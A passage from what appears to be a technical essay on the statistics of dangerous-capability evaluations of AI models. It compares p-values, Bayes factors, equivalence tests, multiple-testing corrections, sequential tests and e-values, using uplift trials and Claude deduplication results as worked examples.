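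Other results were less reassuring. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on the domain, which is above Amazon's separate criterion of 10%. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans almost enough to count, but had no detectable effect on their science. In at least one domain, the effects on new and revised plans were significant in opposite directions, and the rule can't flag a measure when that happens.

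### What each condition costs

Each condition makes a false alarm less likely and a miss more likely. The table shows by how much for one measure scored from 0 to 10, so 10% of the scale is one point. It assumes 45 new plans with the model, 92 without it, and 45 revised plans. It also assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores on the two days, a correction for 20 tests, and the same true effect of the model on new and revised plans.

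| Conditions required | No true rise | True rise of 5% of the scale | True rise of 10% | True rise of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 5%, new plans | 5% | 57% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Also significant after correction | 0.25% | 16% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Also an observed rise of at least 10% | 0.01% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Also all of this for revised plans | Under 0.001% | 0.1% | 28% | 96% |

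With all the conditions in place, false alarms almost disappear, but the rule misses a true rise of exactly 10% nearly three times out of four. A larger study would not fix this. When the true rise equals the minimum, chance puts the observed rise below it half the time in each comparison, however many people take part. (The full rule looks at many measures and needs only one to pass, which gives it more chances to catch a model than the table suggests.)

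By the same figures, a flag on this one measure would favour a 10% rise over no rise by more than 10,000 to 1. The absence of a flag would favour no rise over a 10% rise by only 1.4 to 1, and over a 15% rise by about 22 to 1. Amazon's radiological finding is therefore hard to dismiss as luck. Its three negative findings and the negative retest are good evidence against large effects, but weak evidence against effects close to Amazon's definition of "material".

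That is backwards for a developer that considers a miss worse than a false alarm, even though it is reasonable to avoid acting on trivial differences.

### Designing a trial to find danger or rule it out

In January 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues proposed statistical standards for uplift studies based on the opposite concern, arguing that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They say researchers should therefore choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruit enough people to detect it at least 95% of the time at a 5% significance level. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple testing and publishing the raw p-values alongside the corrected ones.

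If a trial has 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate, either result favors one hypothesis over the other, "no effect" or "the effect of concern", by 19 to 1. The Active Site trial's result was 1.5 to 1 against a doubling. Such a trial would improve on most existing studies, but a developer who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would want to accept more false alarms to reduce the chance of a miss.

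Vaccaro and colleagues also say that researchers who get a non-significant result should run an equivalence test instead of claiming there was no difference. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, as does a test whose null hypothesis is that the model has crossed the threshold. The researcher sets a margin in advance and claims equivalence only if the test rejects every effect outside it. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. For a dangerous capability, only the upper end matters, because a model that makes novices worse at building viruses is not a threat.

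Whether the Active Site trial would pass depends on the margin. The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so the trial excludes a rise of 10 points. It also excludes a fivefold increase in the odds (p ≈ 1%). Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth detecting. The trial narrowly fails to exclude a tripling of the odds (p = 5.1%) and doesn't come close to excluding a doubling (p = 15%). A 10-point margin would allow a model to raise the success rate from 6.6% to 16%, which more than doubles the number of novices who can do the work.

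The margin therefore has much the same role as the within-hypothesis prior in a Bayes factor. Both require someone to say what effect would count as dangerous, but a margin is easier for outsiders to check because it is a single number.

Ruling out an effect takes even more people than detecting it. These approximate group sizes assume a one-sided test at the 5% significance level and a 6.6% success rate without AI.

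| Effect of concern | People per group to detect it 95% of the time | People per group to rule it out 95% of the time, if AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled odds | 550 | 730 |
| Tripled odds | 190 | 290 |

Active Site's trial had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people in total. A study of that size would detect a doubling of the odds only about a quarter of the time at this base rate. Earlier studies of biological risk were often smaller, including one with 15 teams that found no significant uplift.

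Researchers can change a trial's design as well as recruit more people. If 30% of people could finish the task without AI, detecting doubled odds would take 190 people per group instead of 550. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, to get a realistic idea of the base rate, or longer trials, to give more people time to finish. Scoring partial progress also helps if the steps predict the final result well.

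Time may be a tighter limit than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR's post compares with the cost of leading biology benchmarks. But it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests developers run on each model. That would work only for releases a developer can reverse, because a model might operate with weak safeguards for months before a trial showed it needed stronger ones.

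Amazon's study was large enough to support an equivalence test. Such a test would clear a model on a measure only if the data excluded a 10% rise in new plans. Under the assumptions in the table of conditions, it would clear a harmless model 98% of the time and wrongly clear a model with a true 10% rise 5% of the time. Amazon's full rule would fail to flag the second model 72% of the time. Clearing a whole domain would require every measure to pass, so the chance of clearing a harmless model would be lower than 98%, but "no material uplift" would then be a conclusion supported by the data rather than a failure to detect uplift.

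## Allow for many tests and repeated looks

Claude Opus 4's 15 successes in 46 deduplication attempts have a p-value of 3.0%, if this was the only test. Suppose instead that a developer runs ten independent tests of 46 attempts each, and the model's true success rate is exactly 20% on all of them. The chance that at least one test yields 15 or more successes is

1 − (1 − 0.0304)^10 = 27%.

A developer who reports only the most striking of the ten results is therefore reporting something that would happen by chance more than one time in four. Repeatedly checking a single count as it grows has a similar effect, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm.

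### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists call the first problem the look-elsewhere effect. Lyons illustrates it with an archaeologist who noticed that a line through two Stonehenge stones pointed at an ancient monument in France. The chance that those two stones would point at that monument by coincidence was small. But the chance that some pair of stones points at some ancient monument somewhere in the world is above 50%.

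Physicists calculate a local p-value for an excess at the place where they found it, and a global p-value for an excess at least as significant anywhere they looked. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. The ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson in a search of masses from 110 to 600 GeV. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives a trial factor of about 100 for that search, which lowered the significance from 5.9 sigma to 5.1.

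Neighbouring masses share much of the same data, so physicists can't just count the masses they tested. The standard solution comes from *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010). Physicists simulate about 100 experiments that contain no new particle and count how often the significance rises past a low level as the search moves along the mass range. A formula then extends that count to high levels, where counting directly would take around 10 million simulations. In the paper's example, the range held the equivalent of 5.6 independent places to look, which gives a trial factor of about 22 at three sigma and 36 at five. The factor grows with significance because a stronger peak can be located more precisely, so more distinct peaks could fit in the range.

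Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Binary Hypothesis Testing* that a test fixed in advance needs no correction for the number of places searched. But in a search with a trial factor of 20, the best spot must reach 3.8 sigma to be as surprising as 3 sigma at a spot chosen beforehand.

### What counts as "elsewhere" for an AI model

A developer may test a model for many capabilities, with several tasks for each, and repeat the tests on every new version. If each of 20 versions makes 29 attempts at a deduplication task and has a true success rate of exactly 20%, there is a 64% chance that at least one version reaches the 10 successes needed to reject "not crossed" at the 5% level.

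Running many tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good combinations of prompts and tools and reports the one with the fewest successes. If the true success rate is 20%, the developer would wrongly rule it out 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a single combination.

Physicists have no agreed definition of "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues note that a student might count only one analysis, while the head of a laboratory might count every analysis done there. They recommend that physicists always state which definition they used. An AI developer could count the tasks for one capability, all the tests of one model, or every model it has released. Readers can learn little from the published p-value unless they know which of these the developer counted and how many tests went unreported.

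Some physics searches cover thousands of distributions at once. Their teams repeat the entire search on simulated data with no new particle and record how often the most striking result is at least as striking as the one in the real data. A developer could similarly run its whole set of tests on older models that everyone agrees are below the threshold, but there are few such models. Even if none of 20 produced a result as alarming as the new model's, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of such a result from a model below the threshold would be 14%.

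### The price of a Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Amazon used in its uplift study. With ten tests, each must have a p-value of 0.5% or less. Here is the effect on tasks with 29 attempts each and a 20% threshold rate.

| Rule for each task | Successes needed to flag | Chance of any flag in ten tasks, all with a true rate of 20% | Chance of flagging one task with a true rate of 30% | Same, true rate of 50% |
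|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 10 | 40% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% level divided by ten | 13 | 2% | 7% | 77% |

The correction nearly eliminates false alarms, but the test then misses 93% of models with a true rate of 30%. Getting back to a 36% chance of detecting them would take about 90 attempts per task instead of 29.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% no matter how the tests are related, but it overcorrects when their results tend to rise and fall together. If ten tests always gave the same result, a p-value of 3% would need no correction, but Bonferroni would raise it to 30%.

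### When correction hides a real risk

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient multiple-testing corrections for uplift studies because a strict one can hide a real risk. Drug regulators have faced the same problem with side effects. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, Benda (2017) called correcting for many tests counterproductive when the tests are used to flag possible harms.

The false alarms that the correction prevents also do fairly little harm. The 40% in the table applies to a model exactly at the threshold on all ten tasks, and restricting such a model would not be a serious mistake. If the model's true rate were 10% on every task, the uncorrected rule would flag it only 0.3% of the time, or about 1% of the time with 40 tasks. Correction matters more when "not crossed" means a rate close to the threshold, or when the developer wants to announce which capability the model has.

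The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a milder correction that limits the expected share of flags that are false, instead of the chance of any false flags. The evaluator ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5%, and so on up to 5%. The evaluator then flags the largest p-value that meets its limit, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose the four highest counts in ten tasks are 13, 12, 12 and 11 successes out of 29, and no other task has more than 9. Their p-values are 0.2%, 0.7%, 0.7% and 1.97%. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all four tasks, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

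Grosso and colleagues recommend this procedure for screening, followed by a targeted test on fresh data. A developer could do the same by running 29 new attempts at every task that reaches 10 successes and flagging the task only if it reaches 10 again. The false-alarm rate per task would be 0.24%, about the same as with the Bonferroni correction, but the chance of detecting a 30% success rate would be 13% instead of 7%. The developer could keep the stronger safeguards in place until the second round finished.

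The burden of proof also affects whether multiple tests need a correction. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each for a different dangerous capability, and clears a model only if every test rules out its capability at the 5% level. If the model has one of those capabilities, the developer can clear it only if the test for that capability is wrong, so the chance of wrongly clearing it is at most 5% without any correction. However, a harmless model also has to pass all ten tests. If it has an 81% chance of passing each one, as it would with 90 attempts and a true success rate of 10%, it passes all ten only 12% of the time.

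If a developer instead publishes ten separate claims that a capability is absent, at least one is more likely to be wrong. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this case. With 29 attempts and ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction would allow no successes instead of one, which makes a model harder to clear.

### How a Bayesian pays for looking in many places

A Bayesian accounts for many possible capabilities in the prior odds. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed at least one of ten thresholds, and treats the ten crossings as equally likely and independent. The prior probability for each is then 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7%. A result like Opus 4's, with a Bayes factor of 14, raises that to about 50%. An evaluator who started with even odds on that one threshold would end at 93%.

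Grosso and colleagues observe that both methods correct for a wide search, the p-value afterwards and the Bayes factor in advance. The Bayesian correction depends on how plausible each capability was beforehand, not on how many tests the developer ran. If an evaluator had a good reason to assign a 50% prior probability to the model having crossed one threshold, nine unrelated tests wouldn't change the conclusion about it. But an evaluator who assigns 50% to each of ten independent thresholds has assumed, perhaps without noticing, a 99.9% chance that the model has crossed at least one.

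Bayesians can also pool the tasks, as in the hierarchical model for the Active Site trial. Pooling makes a lone high score less alarming, much as correcting for multiple tests does. Suppose results on other tasks suggest that success rates average about 15%, and this information is worth 20 attempts. A task with 10 successes in 29 attempts has an estimated rate of (3 + 10) / (20 + 29), or 27%, instead of the observed 34%. The probability that its true rate is above 20% is 85%, compared with 97% under a flat prior.

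If a model is poor at nine tasks but dangerous at the tenth, pooling the results would pull the estimate for the tenth towards the others and could understate the danger. The evaluator should pool only tasks where success on one makes success on the others more likely.

Pooling can also reveal a risk that separate tests miss. Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 29 attempts on each of ten tasks, and we test against a success rate of 20% on every task. No single result is significant at the 5% level, even without correction, but the pooled result of 80 successes in 290 attempts has a p-value of about 0.1%. Physicists likewise combine different decays of a particle into one test when theory fixes their relative rates, and then need no correction for the number of decays.

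### Stopping when the result looks clear

Optional stopping means deciding whether to continue an evaluation after looking at the results so far. It is tempting when each attempt is expensive. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that people who test AI products often use only 10 to 50 cases and decide as they go which to run and when to stop.

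An ordinary p-value assumes that the number of attempts doesn't depend on the results. Suppose an evaluator plans up to 29 attempts, calculates the p-value after every attempt from the tenth onwards, and stops as soon as it is below 5%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would be flagged 9.8% of the time, twice the 4.9% for a single test at the end. With no limit on attempts, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

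Grosso and colleagues consider repeated checking a small problem in particle physics, because the highest significance it produces grows extremely slowly and so seldom gets near five sigma, and because physicists usually analyse their data in a few large batches. The 5% level is only 1.6 sigma, so it offers much less protection.

Medical researchers often plan a few looks at the data in advance and use stricter cutoffs for them. Suppose an evaluator looks after 29 attempts and, if the result isn't significant, again after 46. The ordinary cutoffs of 10 and 15 successes give a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Requiring 11 successes at the first look lowers the rate to 3.9%. The evaluator can stop early, but only at the planned first look.

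### In what sense Bayes factors are immune

Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that Bayesians may collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven". *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) separates three versions of this claim.

In one version, the Bayes factor for a given set of results is the same whatever rule ended the evaluation. The decision to stop depends only on results that the evaluator has already seen, so it has the same probability under both hypotheses and cancels. If Anthropic had stopped at 46 attempts because it liked the count, Opus 4's Bayes factors would not change. (The cancellation fails if an evaluator stops because of relevant information left out of the calculation, such as an unrecorded pilot run.)

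Bayes factors are also calibrated under any stopping rule, provided that the models' true success rates are distributed as the priors assume. Among all evaluations that start at even odds and stop with a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of "crossed", "crossed" should be true three times as often as "not crossed".

The strongest guarantee for repeated looks is a limit on false alarms. If the null hypothesis is a single rate and is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the evaluation continues. This is because the Bayes factor then averages exactly 1 at any stopping point, and a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can't be 20 or more in over a twentieth of cases.

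That guarantee weakens when the null is a range. For "any rate below 20%", it holds only on average over the within-hypothesis prior, and it can fail badly for a particular rate. Suppose an evaluator uses flat priors on each side of 20% and flags a model as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 20. Two successes in the first two attempts are enough to flag a model. They give a factor of 31, because most rates below 20% would almost never produce them. This rule would flag a model with a true rate of exactly 20% in 11% of evaluations of up to 29 attempts, and with certainty if the attempts continued forever. It would rarely flag models with much lower rates, which keeps the average below 5%.

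Calibration has a similar weakness. In simulations from *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), Bayes factors were somewhat miscalibrated for particular effect sizes even with a fixed sample size, and much more so under optional stopping. Some standard default priors also depend on the planned sample size, and with those priors even the first version of the claim fails. Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about relying on these guarantees when the stakes are high and nobody fully believes the priors, both of which are true of a decision about a dangerous capability.

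### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, sets the stopping rule in advance. The evaluator picks two exact success rates to compare, updates the likelihood ratio after every attempt, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower limit. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19.

Suppose the two rates are 20% and 40%. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Five straight successes flag the model, because 2^5 is 32, while four give only 16. Eleven straight failures clear it, because 0.75^11 is 0.042, just under 1/19. A mixed record takes longer. Sonnet 4's final count gives a ratio of 0.61 and Opus 4's gives 4.4, so neither would have ended the test at that point. (Anthropic didn't publish the order of the successes, so the ratio might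 have crossed a limit earlier.)

If the true rate is 20% or 40%, the test takes about 30 attempts on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs nearly 60. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who apply Wald's method to dangerous capabilities, report needing up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The reduction is smallest when the true rate is between 20% and 40%. At 29%, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, so the test takes about 50 attempts on average and sometimes far more. An evaluator needs a maximum number of attempts and a rule for what happens if the test reaches it without a verdict.

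"Cleared" in this test means only that a 20% success rate fits the results much better than 40%. A model with a true rate of 20% has an 8.6% chance of failing eleven times in a row, so that result doesn't rule out 20% at the 5% level. To rule out the threshold rate, the evaluator should make it the higher of the two rates compared. With rates of 10% and 20%, clearing a model takes 25 straight failures.

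### E-values

Statisticians have recently generalised this kind of test. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets against the null before each attempt, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the null were true. The e-value is the number of dollars they end with. Under the null, the chance that their money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so an evaluator can check after every attempt and stop whenever they like.

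The likelihood ratio between two exact rates is an e-value. When the null is a range such as "20% or below", only some Bayes factors are e-values. Grünwald and Koolen (2025), in *Supermartingales for One-Sided Tests*, show that the evaluator can average the likelihood over any prior on rates above the threshold, but must compare that average with the likelihood at the threshold rate, rather than with an average over the lower rates.

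The 20% and 40% rates show why. If the true rate is θ, one more attempt multiplies the ratio on average by

2θ + 0.75(1 − θ) = 0.75 + 1.25θ,

which is exactly 1 at a rate of 20% and less than 1 at any lower rate. The bet is fair at the threshold and loses money below it. For Opus 4, the Bayes factor of 14 from flat curves on both sides therefore doesn't qualify. The factor of 1.6, which compares a flat curve above 20% with exactly 20%, does.

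This protection requires stronger evidence. Opus 4's final count has a p-value of 3.0%, but no prior could give it an e-value above 7.5, well short of 20, because 7.5 is the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rate. With a rate of 30% as the alternative, the model needs 17 successes in 46 attempts for the e-value to reach 20, compared with 15 for the ordinary test. Grosso and colleagues see little reason to switch to e-values when the amount of data is fixed in advance.

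A low e-value against "not crossed" doesn't show that a model is safe, because a small bet wins little even when the null is false. To clear a model, the evaluator needs a second bet, against "crossed". If that bet assumes a true rate of 5%, each failure multiplies the money by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, and each success divides it by 4. Clearing the model then takes 18 straight failures, or about eight more failures for each success along the way.

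Zhou and colleagues use a similar pair of bets for audits in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing the last result. One bet is against the claim that the system performs adequately on every sizeable group of inputs. The other is against the claim that the auditor's search will eventually find a group on which it doesn't. In their experiments, the audit sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 cases. As with red-teaming, passing the audit shows that the system is sound only if the auditor would have found any weakness that existed. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to stop testing a language model once the estimate of its error rate is precise enough.

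E-values can also be used for many tests at once, because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if the tests are related. If nine of ten tasks have e-values near zero, the tenth has to reach about 200 to bring the average to 20. That is ten times the threshold for a single test, the same factor as in a Bonferroni correction. But several moderately high values can also bring the average to 20. An evaluator can give more weight to the tasks that matter most, as long as the weights are fixed before testing.

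## Compare how stable the verdicts are

Claude Sonnet 4's 8 successes in 29 deduplication attempts have a p-value of 21% and a Bayes factor of 1.7. These numbers measure different things, but a developer who bases a verdict on either one has to decide how many successes are enough. In a single evaluation of fixed length, that cutoff determines how often a rerun would change the verdict.

### Both rules are cutoffs on the count

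If the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance, each extra success lowers the p-value for the hypothesis that the model has not crossed the threshold. With 29 attempts and a 20% threshold rate, flagging the model when p is below 5% is therefore the same as flagging it at 10 or more successes.

The Bayes factor also rises with each success. When the hypotheses are exact rates of 30% and 20%, replacing one failure with a success multiplies it by 1.5/0.875, or 1.71. When the hypotheses are the ranges above and below 20%, dividing both averaged likelihoods by the probability of the count at exactly 20% leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. After that division, the likelihood rises with the count for every rate above 20% and falls for every rate below it, so the Bayes factor rises whatever curves the evaluator chose. The table uses flat curves.

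| Successes in 29 attempts | p-value against "not crossed" | Bayes factor, "above 20%" against "below 20%" | Bayes factor, "above 20%" against "exactly 20%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 36% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 21% | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 10.8% | 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 2.0% | 26 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.7% | 80 | 8.7 |
| 13 | 0.2% | 277 | 27 |

Shively and Walker (2013), in *On the Equivalence between Bayesian and Classical Hypothesis Testing*, prove the general result for an exact null and a one-sided alternative. The prior and the Bayes factor bar together affect the test only by setting its false-alarm rate, so two rules with the same false-alarm rate have the same power. The proof is for continuous measurements, but it extends to counts.

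The equivalence is less general when a second quantity is unknown, such as the control group's success rate in an uplift trial. In the normal-curve models that Shively and Walker studied, a Bayesian test matched the classical one only if the prior on that second quantity was suitably vague.

The decision rule with prior odds and a loss ratio is also a cutoff. In the earlier example, it cleared a model with 5 or fewer successes.

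### Rerun the evaluation

Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%, so the correct verdict is "crossed". Here is how four rules would treat the model if the developer ran the 29 attempts twice. The Bayes factors use flat curves on each side of 20%.

| Rule | Successes needed to flag | Chance of flagging | Two runs agree | Both flag | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate above 20% | 6 | 91% | 83% | 82% | 1% |
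| Bayes factor above 3 | 9 | 52% | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| p-value below 5% | 10 | 36% | 54% | 13% | 40% |
| Bayes factor above 10 | 11 | 23% | 65% | 5% | 59% |

The p-value rule falls between the two Bayesian rules. A cutoff of 9 gives the least stable verdicts because the model averages 8.7 successes, so about half its runs fall on each side of the cutoff.

Agreement alone is a poor measure of a rule. Two runs agree more often with a bar of 10 than with a bar of 3, but mostly because both fail to flag the model. Tests that put the burden of proof the other way can have the same problem. A 5% test whose null is "crossed" clears a model only at 0 or 1 successes. If a model's true rate is 10%, well below the threshold, the test clears it only 20% of the time. Two runs on that model agree 68% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases both fail to clear it.

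Results still vary between runs if the developer reports the strength of the evidence instead of a verdict. A model with a true rate of 30% gets between 6 and 12 successes in about five out of six runs. Over that range, the p-value falls from 54% to 0.7% and the Bayes factor rises from 0.39 to 80. The developer needs more attempts per run to reduce this variation. With about 200 attempts, the 5% test would flag this model 95% of the time, and two runs would reach the same verdict nine times in ten.

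### Comparisons that seem to favour one method

Some simulations find that one method performs better, usually because the researchers gave the methods different error rates. Linde and colleagues compared ways of showing that two groups are practically equivalent, and recommended Bayes factors because the usual frequentist test rarely detected equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the study but adjusted every method to the same maximum false-positive rate. They simulated 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of effect size, sample size, margin and prior.

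The Bayes factor and the best frequentist test then succeeded almost equally often in every case. The width of the prior no longer mattered, because the adjustment cancelled its effect. To hold false positives to 5%, the bar for the Bayes factor had to be between 4 and 196, depending on the case. A fixed bar of 3, one of the two that Linde and colleagues used, was therefore more lenient than a 5% test in every case.

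*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings of AI models by a Bayesian score with rankings by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the Bayesian ranking settled after an average of about 44 attempts per problem, compared with about 70 for Pass@k. But Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a flat prior, the Bayesian ranking is identical to ranking by the plain average at every sample size. The ranking settled sooner because it didn't use Pass@k, so an evaluator could get the same benefit from the plain average, without Bayes' theorem.

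Bayesian methods can give steadier results when the prior adds real information. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) placed new models on a scale made from six known ones. They had run each known model ten times on every question, so they knew which questions separated strong models from weak ones. The placements held when they cut the test from 50 questions to 20. With 10 or fewer questions, the most likely position had a probability below 50%. A frequentist test could also use data on question difficulty, although the Bayesian calculation makes such data easy to include.

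### Reruns in which the scoring changes

The rerun table assumes fixed scoring. When another AI model marks the answers, the same transcript can pass once and fail the next time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judge's verdicts on individual prompts changed in a rerun with identical settings. The researchers had chosen two closely matched models to compare, so the figure would probably be lower for an uneven pair. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) repeated a fixed evaluation ten times on each of four test cases, and only one case got the same verdict in at least eight runs.

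A small amount of scoring noise can change the verdict when a result is near the cutoff. Suppose a model succeeds in exactly 10 of 29 attempts, and re-marking the same attempts would reverse each mark with a probability of 5%. There is then a 19% chance that the new count is below 10 and the 5% test no longer flags the model.

An evaluator can reduce this noise by marking each answer several times and taking the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared such majorities with the majority of 50 markings. On average, 3 markings were enough to match it 90% of the time, and 11 were enough for 95%. For questions on which the judge's verdict often varied, reaching 90% took 15 markings, and on the hardest of them even 50 were not enough for 95%. Repeated marking makes the score of each attempt more reliable, but it does not increase the sample size, which remains 29 attempts.

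### Change the within-hypothesis prior

The p-value cutoff stays at 10 successes whatever anyone believes about how capable models perform. The Bayes factor cutoffs depend on it.

| "Not crossed" means | "Crossed" means | Successes needed, factor above 3 | Successes needed, factor above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate below 20% | 20% to 50% | 8 | 9 |
| Any rate below 20% | Any rate above 20% | 9 | 11 |
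| 10% to 20% | Any rate above 20% | 10 | 11 |
| Exactly 20% | Exactly 40% | 10 | 11 |
| Exactly 20% | Exactly 30% | 10 | 12 |
| Exactly 20% | Any rate above 20% | 11 | 13 |

If flagging requires a Bayes factor of at least 3, a model with a true success rate of 30% gets flagged 68% of the time under the top row's prior and 23% under the bottom row's. Sonnet 4's 8 successes would be enough only under the top row's prior. If flagging requires a Bayes factor of at least 10, the two rates fall to 52% and 7%.

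*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) gives a simpler example. Five heads in five tosses have a p-value of 1 in 32 if the coin is fair. The same tosses favour "always heads" over "fair" by 32 to 1, but favour a slightly biased tosser over "fair" by only 1.17 to 1. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves for one model that widening or narrowing the prior can reverse the conclusion as well as change its strength. The conclusion from Sonnet 4's count also reverses with the prior, as the Bayes factor ranges from 0.36 to 4.5.

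An exact null at least limits how lenient the Bayes factor rule can be. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) shows how to choose the alternative that makes the factor most likely to exceed a given value. With 29 attempts and a null of exactly 20%, no alternative can raise the factor above 3 with fewer than 10 successes, because even the best-fitting rate gives only 2.7 at 9. The most lenient Bayesian rule that requires a factor above 3 therefore has the same cutoff as the 5% test.

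A developer could remove the dependence on the prior by choosing the false-alarm rate first and setting the Bayes factor bar to match, as Shively and Walker recommend. At 5%, every prior in the table would then give a cutoff of 10. But this turns the Bayes factor rule into the p-value rule and loses the main reason for using Bayes factors to decide, which is that a bar derived from the prior odds and the losses gives the lowest average loss if models' true rates follow the evaluator's prior. Under the same condition, a bar matched to a 5% false-alarm rate usually gives a higher average loss.

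### Change the null, the sample size and the stopping rule

Changing the null from "not crossed" to "crossed" lowers the p-value cutoff for flagging a model from 10 successes to 2. Under the Bayesian rule, with flat curves and a required Bayes factor of 3, the cutoff is 9 successes if the developer needs evidence to flag a model and 6 if the developer needs evidence to clear it. The strength of the evidence doesn't change, because reversing the hypotheses only turns a Bayes factor of 1.7 into 1/1.7.

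The Bayesian verdict is steadier here but less cautious. With a bar of 3, the rule clears a model that gets 5 successes, and a model with a true rate of exactly 20% gets 5 or fewer 46% of the time. To be as cautious as the 5% test, the rule needs a bar of about 100 in favour of "not crossed". The Bayes factor is 87 to 1 at 2 successes and 376 to 1 at 1 success, so a bar of 100 clears a model only if it gets 0 or 1 successes.

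A 5% test keeps roughly the same false-alarm rate at every sample size, apart from small jumps because successes come in whole numbers. A Bayes factor bar may not. With flat curves on both sides of 20%, its false-alarm rate settles down as the sample grows. This follows from the match between one-sided p-values and posterior probabilities described earlier, which Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, also derive. In an example with a flat prior in *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020), both come to 1.79%. The flat prior puts four times as much weight above 20% as below, so in a large sample

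Bayes factor ≈ (1 − p) / (4p),

where p is the p-value. A bar of 3 then amounts to a p-value of 7.7%, and a bar of 10 to one of 2.4%.

If "not crossed" means exactly 20%, a fixed Bayes factor bar becomes stricter without limit as the number of attempts grows, which is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox again. A factor above 3 requires a p-value of about 2% with 29 attempts and about 0.07% with 4,600. The bar's strictness also depends on the alternative hypothesis. *On the Existence of Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests* (2018) chooses the alternative to make a high factor as likely as possible, and recommends raising the bar as the sample grows. With an alternative chosen this way, a fixed bar of 3 would produce false alarms about 7% of the time, however many attempts the developer ran.

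The p-value depends on the stopping rule. Suppose a model succeeds twice in 29 attempts, and the second success comes on the last attempt. If the evaluator planned to make 29 attempts, the p-value against "crossed" is 5.2%, so a 5% test does not clear the model. If the evaluator planned to stop at the second success, the p-value is the probability of at most one success in the first 28 attempts, which is 1.5%, so the test clears the model. The Bayes factor is 87 to 1 in favour of "not crossed" under both plans.

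A Bayes factor rule can still produce different verdicts when the stopping rule changes. With flat curves and a bar of 20, looking after every attempt flags a model at exactly 20% in 11% of evaluations, while looking once, after 29 attempts, flags it in 2%.

### At the threshold, a larger sample doesn't help

More attempts make verdicts steadier for models well above or below the threshold but hardly help for a model exactly at it. If the rule is to flag any observed rate of at least 20%, a model with a true rate of 20% gets flagged 54% of the time with 29 attempts, 44% with 46, 52% with 460 and 51% with 4,600.

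Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, derive this result for factories. Manufacturers often approve a production process if its capability index is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the average part to the nearest tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. Inspectors estimate it from 20 to 50 parts, and the chance of approval is approximately

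Φ(√n × (true index − 1.33) / σ),

where Φ is the area under a normal curve to the left of a value, n is the number of parts and σ, the spread of the estimate before dividing by √n, is about 1. If the true index is exactly 1.33, the bracket is zero and the chance of approval is 50% for any n. A larger sample only narrows the range of processes that face near-even odds, in proportion to 1/√n.

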